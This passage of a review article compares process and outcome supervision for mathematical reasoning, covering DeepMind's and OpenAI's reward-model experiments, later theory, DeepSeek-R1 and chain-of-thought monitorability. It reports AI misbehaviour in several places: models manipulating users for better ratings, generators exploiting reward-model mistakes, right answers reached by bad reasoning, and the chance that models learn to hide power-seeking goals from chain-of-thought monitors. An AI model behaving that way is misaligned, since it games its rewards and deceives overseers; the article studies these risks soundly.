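The team compared both reward models' predictions with the outcome labels and the human step labels on 913 steps that raters had checked. The ORM's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85 percent of the time and with the outcome labels, the kind it was trained on, 77 percent of the time.

Part of this gap is unsurprising. After "4 × 2 = 8 dozen", an ORM has no evidence that the solution will go wrong two lines later, so it predicts "correct", which matches the step label but not the outcome label. But the team found the same pattern when it looked only at the last step, where the ORM's input includes the whole solution. There the two labels can differ only if the answer is right and the reasoning is wrong, so the ORM must have rejected some of these false positives, even though its training labels mark them as correct.

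Uesato and colleagues suspected that a network can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer internally and compare it with the one given. They warned against generalising, because recognising sound steps predicts the outcome well only when bad reasoning rarely reaches the right answer, as in school mathematics. In other settings, misbehaviour such as manipulating users can earn better ratings, and training on those ratings would not teach a reward model to mark it as a mistake.

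### How strong is the evidence?

The difference in trace error between imitation and final-answer training is fairly convincing, since it appears with and without an ORM and whether errors are counted strictly or leniently. Its size is much less certain because the counts are small. When both raters must find a mistake, the error rates of 7.9 and 4.8 percent correspond to about 16 and 10 of 200 solutions.

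The results are weak evidence about whether a PRM is better than an ORM. The two models' trace errors differ by about two solutions in 200, and their final-answer errors by about nine problems out of 1,319. The models were also not independent, since the PRM was an ORM with some extra training on a small set of labels. The experiment therefore could not show what a large set of step labels would do.

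The trace labels were not very reliable. Raters agreed 87 percent of the time on whether a whole solution was free of mistakes, but chance alone would produce about 80 percent agreement because most solutions had none. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. It was 0.915 for marking the first mistake in each training solution, although this figure is a little inflated because the team had already removed the raters who disagreed most. The team explained the difference by saying that solutions with wrong answers usually contain an obvious slip, while mistakes behind right answers are subtler. In one of the five randomly chosen "flawed" solutions in the appendix, the rater's only complaint was a blank line, and the team thought the solution was correct.

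Li and colleagues got a very different result. Their annotators read solutions to 100 GSM8K questions and found no wrong steps in any solution that reached the right answer. But the researchers had chosen questions that the model got right in all three of the solutions being compared, which probably favoured easy questions.

The differences did not carry over to harder problems. The team tested its models, without training them further, on 633 pre-algebra problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Final-answer error was between 63 and 68 percent for every method, with no clear trend by type of supervision. The PRM did no better than majority voting (67.7 against 67.6 percent error). The team did not report trace error on these problems.

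### When to use each kind of feedback

As a general rule, Uesato and colleagues recommended outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. Chip design suits outcome feedback, because engineers can measure a layout's power use and area, while judging each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge. Low trace error matters in factual question answering, where users need to see the sources behind an answer before they can rely on it, and in education, where the steps are part of what the system is meant to provide.

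The DeepMind researchers also argued that process feedback favours reasoning people can follow and removes the incentive to tamper. These reasons echoed Ought's post and Uesato and Kumar's work on decoupled approval. The experiment could not test the second claim because GSM8K offers no opportunity for tampering. The researchers also cautioned that a written trace might not reflect the network's internal computation.

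### Is outcome supervision inherently harder?

DeepMind's results suggested that outcome labels could largely replace step labels. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) supported this by proving that, under standard assumptions, learning from outcomes requires no more data than learning from steps, up to a factor polynomial in the number of steps. Many researchers had expected the gap to be exponential.

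Their method turns outcome data into step data. Given *n* recorded attempts, each with only a total score, a developer looks for a function *r̂* that assigns a reward to every step so that the rewards in each attempt add up as closely as possible to its total. The developer then treats these estimates as if they were step labels. The theorem limits how far *r̂* can misjudge a new policy π, meaning a rule for choosing steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor,

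|*Ĵ*(π) − *J*(π)| ≤ *H*^(3/2) · √(*C* · log(|*R*|/δ) / *n*)

Here *J*(π) is the policy's true average total, and *Ĵ*(π) is its average total according to *r̂*. *H* is the number of steps, and |*R*| is the number of candidate reward functions. The coverage measure *C* is the largest factor by which π takes any particular action in any situation more often than the recorded attempts do.

If *r̂* overrates an early step and underrates a later one by the same amount, the errors cancel and the total still looks right. But if many attempts reach the same situation by different routes and leave it by different routes, the errors before and after it would have to cancel in every combination. That can happen only if the errors hardly vary from route to route, which the proof uses.

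The theorem has four main assumptions:

1. The data are fixed in advance and come from a single policy.
2. The true reward function is among the candidates.
3. The data cover what the new policy will do, so *C* is not too large.
4. The outcome is the sum of the true step rewards.

The third assumption is a problem for language models that write text token by token. The situation at each step is everything written so far, so once two solutions differ, they never share a situation again. Jia and colleagues acknowledged that coverage of single steps then amounts to coverage of whole solutions, and *C* can grow exponentially with length. The fourth assumption rules out false positives. In "4 + 2 = 6" the only step is wrong but the outcome is right, so the true step rewards cannot add up to the outcome label. The theorem therefore concerns how much data a learner needs to maximise its score, and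 has no bearing on trace error.

Jia and colleagues also examined a common way to derive step labels from outcomes: rewarding each step by the chance of success after it. They constructed a case where this leads to the wrong policy, because a path can collect more reward from promising early steps than from a good ending. Rewarding each step by how much it changes the expected result avoids the problem.

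The first assumption matters too, because expert iteration collects new data during training. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied learners that collect their own data. They found an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes under conditions similar to those of the earlier theorem. But they also constructed a two-step problem, with a reward that depends on *d* features, where a learner with step rewards needs on the order of *d*² attempts and one that receives only outcome rewards needs a number exponential in *d*.

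## What OpenAI took from the earlier work, and its alignment reasons for labelling steps

DeepMind trained its PRM on fewer than 10,000 step labels, too few to show the effect of a large set. In May 2023, six months after DeepMind's paper, OpenAI published results using about 80 times as many labels. Lightman and colleagues called their core method very similar to DeepMind's. They trained their ORM almost exactly as OpenAI had trained its verifiers in 2021. They also cited Ought's post for the claim that process supervision is "inherently safer".

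OpenAI also changed the model and the problems. The large-scale experiments used a version of GPT-4 that had extra training on mathematical text but no training on human preferences. The problems came from MATH, a collection of competition problems. DeepMind's models had failed on more than 60 percent of its pre-algebra questions. GSM8K had become too easy by then. Lightman (2023), in the talk *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, said that GPT-4 solved about 92 percent of it, while the best system before GPT-4 had solved 50.3 percent of MATH.

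OpenAI also left out two parts of DeepMind's experiment, and both omissions matter for the safety claims it went on to make. First, DeepMind had used its reward models to train better generators with reinforcement learning. OpenAI skipped that step on purpose, to concentrate on making the reward model reliable. It kept one fixed generator and used the reward models only to choose among that generator's solutions. Second, DeepMind had paid people to look for reasoning errors in solutions that had correct final answers, whereas OpenAI graded the chosen solutions by their final answers alone.

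### How the two teams labelled steps

| | DeepMind, 2022 | OpenAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 530 | about 12,000 |
| Solutions | 1,560 | about 75,000 |
| Step labels | 9,856 | about 800,000 |
| Possible labels | correct, incorrect | positive, neutral, negative |
| Help for raters | a reference solution | the final answer only |
| Solutions chosen | three for each problem where the majority vote was wrong | mostly wrong-answer solutions that the current PRM rated highly |
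| After the first mistake | every later step counts as incorrect | no labels |
| Entry test | at least 3 of 4 solutions right | at least 75% agreement on 30 questions |

In OpenAI's scheme, a positive step is correct and easy to verify, and it brings the solution closer. A neutral step is also correct but makes no progress, such as one that repeats that 16 people share the cookies. Any other step is negative.

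OpenAI withheld reference solutions so that raters would not favour one route to the answer. This had happened in DeepMind's work, where some of the corrected steps that raters wrote stayed too close to the reference solution even though the model was following a different, valid approach.

OpenAI stopped using human-written steps as well. In a first phase, which produced about 5 percent of the data, raters judged several candidates for each next step and could write their own if all were wrong. The resulting solutions often got stuck in reasonable remarks that made no progress, or needed constant correction. In the second phase, the generator wrote whole solutions in advance, and raters stopped at the first step they judged negative.

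Stopping at the first mistake also made the comparison with outcome supervision simpler. If a solution is correct, both methods give the reward model the same information, that every step is correct. If it is wrong, the step labels add the location of the first mistake. Lightman and colleagues argued that providing this location adds little work where no answer key exists, because a person judging whether a solution is correct must look for a first mistake anyway.

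The second phase had ten rounds. In each, OpenAI generated new solutions, scored them with its latest PRM and showed raters the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers. These solutions were informative because each contained a mistake that the PRM had not penalised enough. In a smaller simulation, random selection needed about 2.6 times as much data as a similar selection method to reach the same performance.

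However, this method selects against false positives, which are solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. A solution like "4 + 2 = 6" has the right answer, so raters would seldom see it. Only 13.2 percent of the solutions in the second phase reached the right answer. PRM800K therefore contains much more information about the mistakes behind wrong answers than about bad reasoning behind right ones.

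### The result and DeepMind's near-tie

OpenAI scored each solution by multiplying the PRM's probabilities that each step was correct. Three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give a score of about 0.16, so one doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score. The table shows how often each method chose a solution with the right final answer.

| Selection | 500 MATH problems, 1,860 solutions each | 234 recent exam questions, 100 solutions each |
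|---|---|---|
| PRM | 78.2% | 72.9% |
| ORM | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Majority voting | 69.6% | 61.3% |

The exam questions covered calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, and they came out too late to be in GPT-4's training data. On MATH, the PRM's lead over the ORM grew with the number of solutions. On the easiest problems, the ORM got slightly worse as that number rose, much like the 2021 verifiers, but the PRM did not.

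These figures do not isolate the effect of the labels. The ORM learned from 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, a set more than ten times as large as the PRM's and with none of the same solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with much smaller models. They took one set of solutions and labelled it in three ways, using the large PRM in place of human raters:

- Process labels marked each step up to the first mistake.
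- Clean outcome labels marked a solution correct only if the large PRM accepted every step.
- Ordinary outcome labels came from the answer key.

Process labels worked best at every size of training set, and clean outcome labels worked noticeably better than ordinary ones. Lightman concluded in the talk that false positives explained part of the ORM's disadvantage. Lightman thought the rest came from the ORM's less detailed feedback, and that a lot more outcome data might make up for the missing detail.

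OpenAI also attributed DeepMind's near-tie to the amount of supervision each method received. In OpenAI's small-scale results, a PRM trained on a few solutions did about as well as an ORM trained on many. On this explanation, DeepMind found the two roughly equal because it had compared a small amount of process supervision with a large amount of outcome supervision, and the PRM would have done better with more step labels.

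The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI did not test it on GSM8K. DeepMind's ORM may also have had cleaner labels on GSM8K than OpenAI's had on MATH. Uesato and colleagues expected an ORM to learn to judge steps only where bad reasoning rarely reaches the right answer. Lightman and colleagues wrote that MATH arguably overemphasises false positives, which are solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

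### Which method needed less data?

Uesato and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues appear to contradict each other about the same experiment. The first paper reported that outcome supervision reached a final-answer error similar to that of process supervision with less label supervision. The second summarised the finding as showing that process supervision reached similar error rates with less data.

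DeepMind's claim is about training the generator, where imitation needed far more human writing than final-answer training. OpenAI did not explain what it was counting, but the likeliest reading is that it meant the reward models. If so, both statements can be true:

| What is counted | Outcome supervision | Process supervision | Which needs less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written tokens per problem, for the generator | 1–4 | hundreds | outcome |
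| Labelled solutions, for the reward model | about 680,000 | 1,560 | process |
| Human judgements of steps, for the reward model | 0 | 9,856 | outcome |

Even on this reading, OpenAI's summary is too favourable to process supervision. DeepMind's PRM started as a trained ORM, so it had also learned from the 680,000 solutions, which a program had labelled at almost no cost.

### OpenAI's reasons, tested

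In the July talk, Lightman presented the project mainly as an attempt to make language models reason better, and brought up alignment near the end as a further implication. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), gave alignment more prominence, with a section on it before the results. The paper and the announcement give four reasons for preferring process supervision.

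"Let's Verify Step by Step" argues that process supervision makes reasoning easier to interpret, because a model rewarded for steps people approve of will write steps people can follow. But no model in the experiment received that reward. The same generator wrote all the solutions, whether a PRM or an ORM then chose among them, and nobody measured whether the PRM's choices were easier to read. Readable reasoning may also be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect how the model actually reached its answer.

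**Process supervision directly rewards a chain of thought that humans endorse.** For PRM800K, endorsement meant that a step was mathematically sound and reasonable. The paper's closest example of an unaligned chain of thought is reasoning that reaches the right answer illegitimately, which Lightman and colleagues called "misaligned behavior". They cited DeepMind's experiment as evidence that process supervision reduces it.

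That evidence is clear when comparing imitation with final-answer training, but weak when comparing a PRM with an ORM, as OpenAI did, because their trace errors were close. OpenAI did not measure trace error, so its own results cannot show which of the two gives lower trace error.

The reward would also be less direct than it sounds, since a generator trained this way would be scored by the PRM's predictions rather than by people. In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with matching contents. A generated solution counts five ways to exchange the same colour, out of 30 possible exchanges, and answers 1/6. But Bob's bag holds two balls of the colour Alice gave, so there are ten ways, and the answer is 1/3.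 The PRM did not detect the mistake, so training against it would have rewarded the error.

**Process supervision does not rely on outcomes as a proxy.** This is Ought's argument about systems that learn to exploit an imperfect measure. The step labels avoid rewarding a solution merely for its answer, but OpenAI still gave raters the answers, used them to find convincing wrong solutions, and judged the finished PRM by them. The experiment therefore did not test process supervision on the tasks Ought cared about, where nobody can check the outcome.

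Lightman thought the method could extend to mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to check. Raters would still have to judge the steps, and qualified people were already hard to find. OpenAI had recruited mathematics and physics PhD students for work that was similar to a teaching assistantship but paid somewhat better. Harder mathematics would require scarcer and more expensive experts.

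**Process supervision has a negative alignment tax.** Developers may not adopt a safer method if it performs worse, so OpenAI welcomed the finding that process supervision performed better than outcome supervision, "at least in the math domain". It hoped this would encourage other developers to use the method.

A negative tax requires a method to be both safer and better, and OpenAI had shown only that its method was better. Another reader made this objection in 2023, arguing that the experiments were about making a model more capable and touched on safety only by analogy. A third sarcastically professed shock that better data from more laborious human feedback had worked better. The sarcasm was partly fair, since the step labels carried more information than outcome labels and cost far more to collect, and a full account of the tax would include that cost. Still, it was not obvious in advance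 that the extra information would help so much, especially after DeepMind had found almost no difference.

Lightman went further in the talk, saying that step-level supervision performed better than end-to-end optimisation, which often produces reasoning that is less aligned and harder to interpret. OpenAI had not trained a generator with either method. Later in the talk, Lightman said it was an open question whether the labels could be used to train models that write better solutions.

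### Training models to reason after 2023

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gave one answer to that question in January 2025. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a generator called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning on its final results. A program checked whether each answer was right and whether the response followed the required format. The developers avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, both ORMs and PRMs, and gave three reasons for rejecting PRMs:

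1. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labels do not scale.
3. A generator trained against a PRM learns to exploit its mistakes, and retraining the PRM to keep up takes more computation and complicates the process.

The DeepSeek developers acknowledged that a PRM is good at ranking finished solutions, the use OpenAI had tested. But they objected to using one in large-scale reinforcement learning, where they found that the benefits did not justify the extra computation.

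R1-Zero solved 95.9 percent of the 500 MATH problems that OpenAI had set aside for testing in 2023, when graded on single attempts. OpenAI's PRM had reached 78.2 percent by choosing from 1,860 solutions to each problem. The two systems started from different base models, so the gap is little evidence about the labels themselves. But R1-Zero's result changed what the alignment tax meant in practice, because a developer considering process supervision in 2025 had to compare it with outcome-based reinforcement learning, a much stronger alternative than the ORM of 2023.

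R1-Zero also gave some support to OpenAI's concern about interpretability. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the final R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance, which is a small positive alignment tax.

Readable text can still be a poor guide to how a model reached its answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues edited models' reasoning, for instance by inserting mistakes, and checked whether the answers changed (*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2023). The models relied heavily on their written reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. Larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

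Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning appear to describe their reasoning more faithfully. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, put cues into multiple-choice questions and tested whether models that followed a cue mentioned its influence. Three reasoning models mentioned it much more reliably than all the ordinary models tested. A further experiment suggested that training with reward models makes responses less faithful. The tasks were artificial and covered only one aspect of faithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found that reasoning models were generally more faithful, but not entirely so. Even so, the results are evidence against the assumption that outcome training must produce less trustworthy reasoning than training on the steps.

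Developers now read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes this as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But training a model's written reasoning directly can make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. In March 2026 The Decoder reported that OpenAI had reaffirmed its commitment not to directly optimise its frontier models' chains of thought.

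OpenAI's 2023 experiment is compatible with that policy, because choosing among finished solutions does not train the generator. Training a generator on the PRM's scores for its chain of thought would conflict with the policy. But most of the alignment reasons depend on such training, since a chain of thought can be "directly rewarded" only by training the model that writes it.

OpenAI has not always followed this policy. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that OpenAI had accidentally graded some models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expected that enough grading of this kind would damage monitorability. An outside reviewer, in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally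 grading CoT during RL”*, thought OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the added concern about deploying the affected models. The reviewer estimated a chance of perhaps 3 percent that the training had taught the models to leave worrying things, such as power-seeking goals, out of their written reasoning.

Three co-authors of the 2023 PRM800K paper have since supported a position paper that raises a risk of process supervision, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). Bowen Baker was a senior author, and John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever endorsed it. Korbak and colleagues named process supervision among the things that could make written reasoning less faithful. But they thought it might also make models reason more safely and allow supervision of tasks that are hard to evaluate. They wrote that developers might reasonably accept a small loss in monitorability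 if process supervision greatly improved alignment.
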